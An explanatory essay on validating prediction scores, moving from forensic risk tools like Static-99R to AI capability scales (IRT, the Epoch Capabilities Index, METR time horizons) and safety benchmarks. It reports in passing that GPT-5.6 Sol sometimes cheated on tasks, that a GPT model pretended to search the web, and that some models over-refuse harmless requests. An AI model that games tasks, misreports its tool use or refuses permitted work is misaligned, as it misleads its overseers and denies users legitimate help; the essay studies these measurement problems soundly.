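Even the highest band may have a low rate if the outcome is rare. Weber, Schnyder and colleagues (2025), in *The key role of base rates*, combined studies of four forensic tools with median AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71. They took the lowest and highest base rates they could find in recent statistics and used them to calculate each tool's *positive predictive value*, the share of people labelled high risk who have the outcome.

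| Tool and outcome | Lowest base rate | Predictive value | Highest base rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of Service Inventory–Revised, any offence | 27% | 36% | 53% | 63% |
| Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment, partner violence | 13% | 24% | 46% | 64% |
| VRAG, violence | 13% | 23% | 21% | 35% |
| Static-99R, sexual offences | 2% | 6% | 13% | 33% |

The 6% for Static-99R can be worked out by hand. The pooled studies suggest that it labels 46.4% of the men who go on to reoffend as high risk, and 13.8% of those who don't. At a base rate of 2%, 200 out of 10,000 men reoffend and 9,800 do not. The tool labels about 93 of the 200 and 1,352 of the 9,800 as high risk, so only 93 of the 1,445 labelled men, or 6.4%, reoffend. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 3% to 13%, and the studies used different cut-offs for "high risk" or didn't report them.

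Sandbukt and colleagues found much the same in a real cohort of 858 men released from Norwegian prisons after sentences for sexual offences. Static-99R ranked the men well, with an AUC of 0.76, but only 29 (3.4%) committed another sexual offence over an average follow-up of about six years. Of the 224 men in the two highest risk levels, 17 (7.6%) reoffended, so predicting that all 224 would reoffend would have been wrong for 207.

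The tool is still useful, since the men it labelled high risk reoffended four times as often as the others. A risk of 7.6% may justify a longer interview, but it is far below a legal standard of "more likely than not". Sandbukt and colleagues consider the tool better at ruling people out than at ruling them in. That is true, but the gain is small, since 98.1% of the men it did not label high risk had no new sexual conviction, compared with 96.6% of the whole cohort.

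Because base rates vary so much, Weber and colleagues recommend interpreting a score mainly by its percentile rank and treating the listed reoffending rates with caution. This avoids quoting an outdated rate, but a court that applies a threshold still needs a probability. A rank can also sound more alarming than it should. The 44 Norwegian men who scored 6 or more were in the top 5% of their cohort, but only six of them reoffended.

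### Is any prediction model "validated"?

The third premise, that the new person belongs to a similar population, is harder to defend if, as Van Calster and colleagues argue, researchers can't establish once and for all that a score works. They say that patients differ between places, that hospitals measure predictors and outcomes differently, and that both the patients and the measurements change over time. They call a single external test a "snapshot". In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, for example, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. A model tested only at the specialist centres might give most patients elsewhere the wrong risk.

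They also describe a model for predicting covid-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 cohorts in 16 countries. On average, it predicted about one and a half times as many deaths as occurred. For a new setting, the 95% prediction interval ran from about half the actual number of deaths to more than four times that number. Researchers could calculate this interval because each cohort supplied many outcomes, which showed how much the settings differed, whereas a person in a VRAG category supplies only one outcome.

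Van Calster and colleagues point out that even good results in dozens of varied places would not guarantee that a model works in the next one. A hospital can use a model without that guarantee, but it needs to know how large the error is likely to be. A single test gives no range for the error, but repeated tests can help estimate one. Suppose nine tests of a score gave expected/observed ratios between 0.9 and 1.2. If the next setting is exchangeable with those nine, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the ratios are put in order. The chance that it falls outside the earlier range is then 2 in 10. With 39 earlier tests, the chance would be 1 in 20.

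This reasoning fails if the score's performance is drifting. In the heart operations from 2001 to 2011 described earlier, the expected/observed ratio for the logistic EuroSCORE roughly doubled, so the older results were a poor guide to the next year. The tests also have to vary in the ways the new setting might differ. For example, nine tests in Dutch hospitals would be of little help in predicting how a score will perform at a hospital in Brazil.

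Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a model locally before using it, then monitoring it and updating it when necessary. A hospital that does this can make a limited claim, for example that the model predicts deaths within 30 days accurately enough to guide a particular treatment for its current patients. The hospital would need new evidence if it started treating different patients or used the model for another decision.

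### Cases outside the tested range

A new case is inside the tested range if the test cohorts contained enough people like him, scored in the same way and in similar circumstances. The earlier results then indicate roughly how large the error might be. Outside that range a formula still produces a number, as the Norwegian data show. The equation that Sandbukt and colleagues fitted is:

log-odds of reoffending = −4.84 + 0.48 × score

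| Score | Men in the cohort | Reoffended | Risk from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 114 | 5 (4.4%) | 5% |
| 6 | 35 | 5 (14.3%) | 12% |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 27% |
| 12 | 0 | – | 72% |

At scores of 4 and 6, the equation is close to the observed rates. At 8, its estimate depends almost entirely on the trend among men with lower scores, because four men are too few to check it. Static-99R runs up to 12, but nobody in the cohort scored above 9, so the 72% is based on the assumption that the trend continues. A scale fitted to earlier AI models has the same problem when a new model is more capable than all of them.

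Someone with an ordinary score can also be outside the tested range. A score of 4 may come from a combination of age and record that none of the 114 men had, or the person may differ in some way that the sheet doesn't record. Sandbukt and colleagues cite a German study in which Static-99R could not predict new sexual offences among men who had immigrated from the Near East and North Africa. An assessor could not have known this from the ten items alone.

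## Capability scales fitted to earlier AI models

A new AI model is often more capable than every model used to build the scale, so researchers who rank models regularly have to extrapolate, as the Norwegian equation does for a score of 12. Here each case is a model, a cohort is the models released in one period, and the items are test questions or whole benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule). The score estimates the model's capability. Parole researchers can count arrests, but nobody can observe capability directly, so researchers check the score by how well it predicts results on questions outside the test.

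### From answers to a capability estimate

Most of these scales use *item response theory* (IRT), a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Its usual formula is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's slope, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a slope of 1, the chance is 73% for a model one unit more capable and 27% for a model one unit less capable.

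The formula is a logistic regression, like many risk scores, except that all three numbers are unknown beforehand. Researchers start with a table showing which earlier models answered which questions correctly, and look for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make this table most probable. A question that most models get right gets a low b, and one that strong models get right and weak models get wrong gets a high a. Only the difference between θ and b enters the formula, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero, and they also have to choose a unit.

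To place a new model on the scale, the researchers keep the old values of a and b and find the θ that best fits the model's answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions with a slope of 1, of which 40 have a difficulty of 0, 40 a difficulty of 1 and 20 a difficulty of 2. If a new model answers 60 correctly, its estimated capability is 1.25, because at that value the formula predicts 31.1 correct answers in the easy group, 22.5 in the middle group and 6.4 in the hard group, which add up to 60. Used this way, the test is a fixed score like a parole sheet, since the researchers don't adjust the rule for the new case.

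### Putting two tests on one scale

Newer models usually need harder tests, and a scale fitted only to newer models has its own zero. Researchers can connect it to the old scale with *anchor items*, questions that appear in both tests. If the anchor items are 1.5 units lower on the new scale than on the old one, researchers add 1.5 to every number on the new scale to convert it, so a model at 1.0 on the new scale is at 2.5 on the old one. If the units differ too, they also have to stretch or shrink the new scale.

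Models can link the two tests instead, if researchers run the same ones on both. This works only if some of them get middling scores on both. If the tests are eight units apart in difficulty, a model halfway between them gets about 98% on one and 2% on the other, and those scores are of little use for estimating the distance. Researchers would need a third test of intermediate difficulty.

Two scales with the same name and method may not be comparable if too few results link them. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted a public capability index for internal use. Its version covers about 300 models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so a model's internal score is not directly comparable with its public score.

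### When the questions become too easy

The amount that one question tells researchers about a model's capability is its *information*:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

Information is greatest when P is 50%, because the answer is then hardest to predict. The standard error of the capability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions. The next table assumes a slope of 1.

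| Model's capability above the difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Standard error with 100 questions | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.250 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.23 | 127 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 0.31 | 238 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 0.47 | 553 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.75 | 1,415 |

A question four units too easy for a model gives about one fourteenth as much information as a well-matched one. A test made up of such questions is at its ceiling, where scores no longer separate strong models. On 100 of these questions, the model should get 98.2 right on average, and a model one unit better should get 99.3. Chance typically moves each total by about one question, so the better model could easily score lower. On 100 questions matched to the weaker model, the two would get about 50 and 73 right.

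Using more easy questions helps less than the last column suggests. *Enough is enough*, an analysis of diminishing returns from longer tests, points out that precision adds up this way only if capability alone explains why a model's results on different questions are correlated. Real questions have other things in common. If 50 of them depend on the same trick, a model that knows the trick gets them all right, and the fiftieth adds almost no information.

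### Questions that newer models have trained on

A question can also become easier for newer models than its old difficulty suggests. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers may end up in the training data for later models. Educational testers call a change in an item's difficulty over time *item drift*. In the terms used for prison scores, it is a relation shift, because a model with the same capability now has a different chance of answering correctly.

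In the invented test of 100 questions, the model with a capability of 1.25 should get 60 right. If it has memorised 30 questions, spread evenly over the three groups, it gets those 30 right and 60% of the other 70, for a total of 72. Its estimated capability rises to 1.86. The pattern of answers hardly gives this away:

| Questions | Correct with 30 memorised | Expected from a model with a true capability of 1.86 |
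|---|---|---|
| Easy (40) | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Middle (40) | 27.7 | 28.1 |
| Hard (20) | 10.5 | 9.3 |

The differences are about one question each, well within chance. If drift had lowered the difficulty of every question by the same amount, no number of answers would reveal it, because the formula contains only θ − b, ability minus difficulty. To detect it, researchers need new questions of the same kind that the developers could not have used. If the model gets 72 on the old set and 60 on the new one, memorisation is a likely explanation, provided the two sets are equally hard.

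Drift distorts comparisons between old and new models the most. If all the new models had memorised the same 30 questions, they might still rank correctly among themselves, but each would look too capable compared with an older model that had never seen them. Developers can also train a model on similar tasks without using the actual questions. The model then has a real skill, but its score may overstate how well it handles other kinds of work.

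### Predicting the results of unseen models

Researchers have tested such scales mainly because evaluations are expensive. They run a new model on a few questions or benchmarks, use earlier models' results to predict its scores on the rest, and compare the predictions with its actual scores. This shows how well a scale built on earlier models fits a new one, as long as the test models are later or stronger than those used to build the scale.

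In an early test, *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) used a method based on IRT to predict full scores from a small number of questions. It held out three months of later models in one check and found its predictions "pretty robust", though three months is a short lag. With models split at random, 100 questions per task gave about the same accuracy on one popular leaderboard as a random sample of 400, but this split doesn't test the method on later models.

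In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran a harder test, comparing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. Each method used complete results for the earlier models but only 50 of a new model's answers. They measured error as the average difference, in percentage points, between the predicted and actual accuracy on the whole benchmark.

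They split the models in two ways. The first split was random, with 75% of the models used for building and 25% for testing. For the second, they ranked the models by accuracy and used the weakest half for building and the strongest 30% for testing.

| Method | Error, random split | Error, weak models predicting strong ones | The same with 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample of questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
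| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| IRT combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Sample average with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression easily beat the sample average when the new models were similar to the earlier ones, but did about three times as badly when the new models were stronger. Giving it four times as many answers barely helped, so most of its error was bias. It probably pulled its predictions towards the scores of the weaker, earlier models. IRT did much better on the stronger models, perhaps because its curve keeps a sensible shape beyond the range of the earlier models, but it no longer beat the average score on 50 randomly chosen questions, which uses no data from earlier models.

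The last method in the table, augmented inverse propensity weighting, uses earlier models more cautiously:

estimate = sample average + (1 − share of questions asked) × (predicted average on the questions not asked − predicted average on those asked)

Suppose a new model answers 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 60% right. A predictor based on earlier models predicts that it will get 55% of those 50 right but only 50% of the other 950, so the sample happened to be easy. The estimate becomes 60 + 0.95 × (50 − 55) = 55.25%. If the earlier models' results don't help predict the new model's, a sensible predictor gives roughly the same figure for every question, and the estimate stays near 60%. This explains why the method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even with stronger models, though its advantage almost disappeared at 200 answers.

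*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) repeated the test with different methods, building them from the bottom 50% or 70% of models and using them to predict the top 30%. In this "very difficult setting", a random sample of questions again beat every method except the corrected average.

Neither test used release dates. Fitting to the weakest half of models and skipping the next 20% is harsher than normal use, since a new model is rarely that far ahead of the last one. The result shows what could go wrong after a big jump in capability, but it probably overstates the error for an ordinary release.

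### A test by release date

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) split models by date in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover 23% of the possible combinations. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores. It converts percentages to log-odds, estimates a general level for each model and each benchmark, and adds a correction based on two factors. They cite Ye and colleagues, who had already found in 2023 that scores on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, are largely predictable from one another.

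In the random test, they hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points. For comparison, they note that running the same benchmark with different testing software can change a score by more than 5 points.

The test by date used 27 models released after DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, up to GPT-5.1. For each one, BenchPress was built only on models released earlier and predicted the new model's scores from a few that were revealed. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

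The last two figures are too favourable, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted the revealed scores as predictions with no error. If a model has 25 known scores and ten are revealed, the median of all 25 errors is the thirteenth smallest. Ten of those errors are zero, so the median is only the third smallest of the 15 real errors. This hardly matters when one score is revealed, and 9.20 is a fair summary, but when ten are revealed, the typical error on the unrevealed scores must have been well above 2.57.

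They also tested whether older data make predictions worse. They divided the 84 models into thirds by release date and predicted the newest third from either the oldest or the middle third, with three scores revealed. Predictions from the middle third were better (p = 0.002). This is direct evidence that such a scale ages, although the test doesn't separate the effect of time from that of the growing gap in capability.

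Even small errors in predicted scores can put models in the wrong order. In the random test, BenchPress ordered two models correctly on a benchmark 83.8% of the time, and 92.1% of the time if their true scores were at least five points apart. These are medians across benchmarks, so they don't give an exact rate for pairs less than five points apart, but they suggest that BenchPress did little better than chance on those pairs. As with the AUC, easy pairs raise the average, and a table that includes both GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.5 has many of them. The two best models in a given month are harder to rank.

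Ranking such a pair reliably takes many questions. Suppose one model gets 82% of a benchmark right and another 80%, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions. With 50 questions, the better model would come out ahead only about two times in three, counting ties as half. It would take about 960 questions for the expected difference to reach 1.96 standard errors. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) cites a similar finding by Yauney and colleagues that consistently ranking two models of similar accuracy takes so many questions that a random sample does about as well as a carefully chosen one.

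### Methods that assume the next model is typical

Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, tackle a different difficulty, which is that researchers have often asked different models different questions. Their method works in three steps:

1. It turns each question and each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
2. It compares two models by their answers to similar questions, even if they had none in common, and places models that answer alike near each other on a map.
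3. It predicts a new model's score from the scores of its neighbours.

They tested it on 93 models and 18 tasks from one collection and on 45 models and 16 tasks from another. With eight questions per task, the simple average of the model's own answers was off by 9.2 points in the first collection and 8.1 in the second. The new method was off by 10.9 and 6.0 points, and an ensemble, which combines several predictions, was off by 7.3 and 5.0. An IRT method was off by 34.3 and 13.9 points, so the good IRT results of Zhang and colleagues don't hold in every set-up.

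The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that the new model and the earlier ones are independent draws from the same population. A parole board makes the same assumption, called exchangeability, when it gives a prisoner his band's rate. The assumption is reasonable for another model of a familiar kind but doubtful for a new flagship model, which developers built to be better than the earlier ones and which may have no close neighbours on the map. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found larger errors when they removed a model's closest peers from the data.

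### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a public scale that treats whole benchmarks as items. Epoch AI's *Overview* says it combines 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models that have taken several of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which is the IRT formula with a benchmark score in place of the chance of a correct answer:

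expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It then sets the scale's zero and unit by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated capabilities rose roughly linearly over time, even though the method uses no release dates. This mildly supports the scale, since a meaningless one would be unlikely to order models so closely by date.

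The slope determines how long a benchmark stays useful. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would provide about seven times as much information as WeirdML about a model with a capability score of 145. At 170, WeirdML would provide nearly three times as much as ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI would be close to its ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the capability scale since September 2024. At that rate, they would go from 20% to 80% in just under a year on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.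 This fits Epoch AI's observation that benchmarks tend to reach their ceilings within one to three years.

The index is partly protected against ceilings because Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. A model that scored over 90% on nearly every benchmark would have no ECI until it had taken harder ones. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows why such a rule is needed. In its simplified version of the index, one hypothetical result for a future model gives an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% on the benchmark gives 176 ± 4. That version assumes the same noise at every score, though the paper warns that real scores vary less near the top. Under constant noise, a score of 95% leaves about 5.3 times as much uncertainty as a score of 50%, compared with about 2.3 times under Epoch AI's noise formula, in which noise shrinks towards both ends of the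 scale.

Epoch AI re-estimates the whole ECI scale when new results arrive, so a model's score is not fixed, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. For example, an old model may have taken only benchmark 1, and GPT-5 only benchmark 2. The distance between their scores then depends on how much harder benchmark 2 is, which Epoch AI can estimate only from models that took both. If results from the first such model imply a gap of 14 points and results from a later one imply 18, the estimate will move to about 16. The old model's score then drops by about two points relative to GPT-5's, even though the old model has no new results.

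Re-estimating keeps all the models in an edition on one scale, so comparisons between models should use numbers from the same edition. But the newest models' scores also help set the difficulties used to judge them, so a good fit doesn't show how well the scale predicts unseen cases. For temporal validation, researchers would have to freeze the difficulties and slopes on one date and predict the benchmark scores of models released afterwards.

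Small leads on the index are uncertain. In June 2026, ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first among 198 models with a score of 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's 90% interval for an earlier leader, o3, runs from 145.3 to 148.5. If the intervals for the two newer models were about as wide and their errors were independent, the chance that Fable 5 was really ahead would be about 77%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, one index point corresponds to a difference of at most about five percentage points.

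A single score also doesn't show what each model is good at. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. In the BenchPress data, the first of the two factors was general capability, and all 133 benchmarks counted towards it in the same direction. The second put coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other. Because this factor measures which end a model is relatively better at, not how capable it is, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked above the much stronger GPT-5.5 on it. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four skills, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. With four scales, one model can rank above another on coding and below it on something else, so an overall ranking requires someone to decide which skills matter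 more.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, uses a scale with a more concrete unit. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. In the notation used above, the model is roughly:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, so one unit on the scale is a doubling of task length. The difficulties don't depend on how earlier models performed, so METR doesn't have to re-estimate them. But METR needs tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, and someone has to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes.

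The suite has been running out of such tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, a one-hour task is four doublings below the horizon. With a slope of 1, it provides one fourteenth as much information as a 16-hour task, as in the last row of the earlier table. The five long tasks therefore strongly affect the estimate. If all five took exactly 16 hours, then on those tasks alone a model that solved three would have a horizon of about 21 hours, and one that solved four would have a horizon of about 42 hours. If a model solved all five, they would put no upper limit on its horizon. The other 223 tasks also affect the estimate, but for a model this capable they mainly show that its horizon isn't short.

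Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on the ECI sped up from about 8 to 15 points a year after April 2024, and that METR's time horizon shows a similar acceleration of 40% from October 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that benchmarks are to a large extent a product of the models they test, so both scales may have picked up the same measurement artefact. It adds that the size of a step on the ECI depends on the statistical model's assumptions, much as 15 IQ points need not mean the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale. This dependence matters more for claims about acceleration than for rankings, because stretching part of a scale doesn't change the order of the models.

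METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the definition of success can matter even more than the shortage of long tasks. The model sometimes cheated by passing a task in a way the rules did not allow. Its horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts those attempts, so another model with a horizon of 20 hours could rank above or below it. METR can apply the same rule to every model, but counting cheating as failure penalises a model that might have managed the task within the rules, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do.

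## Whether earlier safety scores can justify ranking newer AI models

Researchers can check a capability score against questions outside the test. A safety score is harder to check because it is meant to predict how much harm a model does once people are using it. Most safety tests send a model harmful requests and score how often it refuses. Suppose two new models score 0.90 and 0.80 on a test that researchers built for earlier models. Anyone who concludes that the first model is safer relies on four premises:

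1. Among earlier models, those with higher scores did less harm in use.
2. The same relation between score and harm holds among newer models.
3. The new models' scores fall in the range where the test can tell models apart.
4. The new models behave under test as they do in use.

A parole board makes much the same argument, but it can look up what earlier prisoners did after release.

### Is there a record of harm to check against?

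Safety tests rarely come with data on the harm that earlier models did. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of such tests, argues that the link between their scales and real-world outcomes is typically unknown. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users' exposure to harm may not fall by half. The review also found that 68% of the tests rely on single exchanges with a model. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety tests and found a similar gap between the tests' purpose and their usefulness for judging released systems.

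Without data on harm, researchers can still check whether tests of the same thing agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label rank models consistently, while safety tests with the same label do not. It doesn't conclude that the safety tests are badly made, since a concept such as fairness may have several dimensions. But when safety tests disagree, a high score on one is weak evidence about the harm another covers.

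*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reached a similar result for AI agents (models that act through tools). Three safety tests ranked the same 18 models differently. In one of them, R-Judge, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 and beat five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Two tests that count compliance with harmful requests agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. This agreement supports a claim about compliance, but not about safety in general.

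### Why incident reports don't settle it

There are few reports of actual incidents for any one model, which limits their use as an alternative outcome. Suppose one model has three serious incidents and another, equally popular, has one. If the two were equally dangerous, four incidents would still split at least this unevenly 62.5% of the time. Incident counts also don't adjust for how many people use each model or what they use it for.

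The count also depends on testing and disclosure. A developer that tests its models thoroughly and publishes the failures may have more recorded incidents than one that does neither. A model that its developer judged too dangerous to release has no incidents in public use, just as a detained defendant has no missed court dates.

Changes in reporting add to the problem. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) includes 346 incidents from a public register for the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 for the next 20 months, a rise from about 19 a month to 84. The totals don't show how much of the rise came from more harm, more use of AI or more thorough reporting.

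Tang and colleagues also tested a different kind of prediction on later data. Their tool takes a description of a new AI product and lists past incidents that the product's designers should learn from. They built the ranking model on products and incidents from the first period, then applied it to 150 products from the next 20 months. For each product, the language model GPT-4o compared the tool's top incident with one chosen by a simple measure of text similarity. It picked the tool's incident in 128 cases (85.3%), compared with 85.7% in the first period.

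This is a useful temporal validation of incident matching, especially because the products had changed. For example, the share that were autonomous agents had risen from 1% to 18%. But the outcome was which incident GPT-4o picked as more relevant, and the model had also been built using GPT-4o's ratings. Tang and colleagues didn't record whether any product later caused harm, and they didn't rank products or AI models by safety.

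### Predictions checked after release

OpenAI researchers have come closer to testing the first premise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared pre-release estimates of how often several GPT-5-series models would misbehave in ChatGPT with how often they did after release. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving users about tool use.

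OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, estimates from these tests predicted the direction of change correctly only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Their alternative, *deployment simulation*, takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes the older model's last reply, and has the new model write one instead. This predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time for the same kinds of misbehaviour. Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With it, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

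These results count against the first premise for one kind of safety test. But the models came from a single developer, whose researchers were promoting the alternative. Deployment simulation also made large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, its estimates for GPT-5.4 were on average no more accurate than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model.

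Rare disasters are even harder to predict. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including one.

### Twenty models or six families

Even with a good measure of harm, researchers would have few models to study. Suppose they find a correlation of 0.7 between a safety score and good behaviour in use across 20 models. To calculate a 95% interval, they convert the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

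z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

Here z is 0.867, with a standard error of 0.243 for n = 20. The interval converts back to correlations of 0.37 to 0.87. This would be reasonable evidence that the score tracks behaviour.

But models from one developer often share training data, safety training and filters. If the 20 models come from six families and the members of each family are nearly copies, n is closer to 6. The standard error is then 0.577, and the interval runs from −0.26 to 0.96, so the data can't rule out that higher-scoring models behave worse. Real models in a family aren't exact copies, so the true uncertainty lies between that for 6 independent models and that for 20.

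Small samples have misled researchers in this field. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, two safety tests had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested that models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The formula above gives an interval of about −0.94 to 0.22 for the seven models, which includes zero.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) show how much dependence between answers can increase uncertainty. They sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, four of them from Anthropic. The odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95% interval was 14.58 to 30.34 when they allowed only for similarities between answers to the same prompt, and 5.70 to 77.55 when they grouped the answers by model. On a logarithmic scale, the second interval is 3.6 times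 as wide, which is the width expected with one thirteenth as many independent observations. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) carried the same reason code, so a mechanism shared by all four models may have produced them.

### Does a score mean the same thing in newer models?

A developer can raise a refusal score by making a model refuse more requests of every kind. To detect this, Weidener and colleagues wrote their prompts in sets of three that differed only in whether the protein was harmless, borderline or potentially dangerous. They calculated Youden's J, the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing gets 0.

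Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at detecting dangerous requests. Someone who had learned from other models that more refusals meant better judgement would have misread these results. But the study covers only one field and classifies requests by the protein involved, which only roughly indicates how much harm an answer could do.

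Newer models may also reach their answers differently. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) studied "risk" in the economist's sense of attitudes to gambles, not how dangerous a model is. In one experiment, models chose between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which is worth 10 tokens on average. GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the gamble and a guaranteed 7.57 tokens, so it would give up some expected winnings for certainty. The figure was 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as neutral because the guaranteed amounts rose in whole tokens.

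Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models increasingly calculate each option's expected value and choose the larger. Older models were closer to neutral when they could see all the options together or reason before answering, which fits this explanation. But Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than other recent models, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. Opus 5 was also the least consistent of the four recent models in the repeated tests, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable.

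A change like this could mean that a test score no longer predicts behaviour in use. Suppose an older model turns down a dangerous shortcut because it avoids gambles, while a newer one turns it down because the expected gain is too small. Both pass the test, but a larger reward might lead only the newer model to take the shortcut. The experiments don't show that this happens. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the value of the gamble from $10 to $10 million, several recent models became more cautious, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been neutral at $10. They also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model acts as an agent. These results are a reason to check the second premise but don't refute it.

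### Perfect scores and changing ranks

Safety tests, like capability tests, can reach a ceiling where almost every model passes almost every item. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined parts of HELM Safety, a widely used collection of tests. In three of those parts, models pass 92% to 94% of the items on average.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) directly compares old and new prompts. The original 2024 AIR-BENCH tests whether models refuse harmful requests. For the new version, Naphade used AI models to rewrite the old prompts and add new ones, then tested 14 models on both sets with the same AI judge. A refusal scores 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. The table gives average scores on the English prompts.

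| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts | Rank, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | tied 1st, tied 1st |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | tied 1st, tied 1st |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 3rd, 3rd |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 4th, 9th |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 5th, 4th |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 6th, 5th |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 7th, 10th |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 8th, 12th |
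| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.63 | 9th, 8th |
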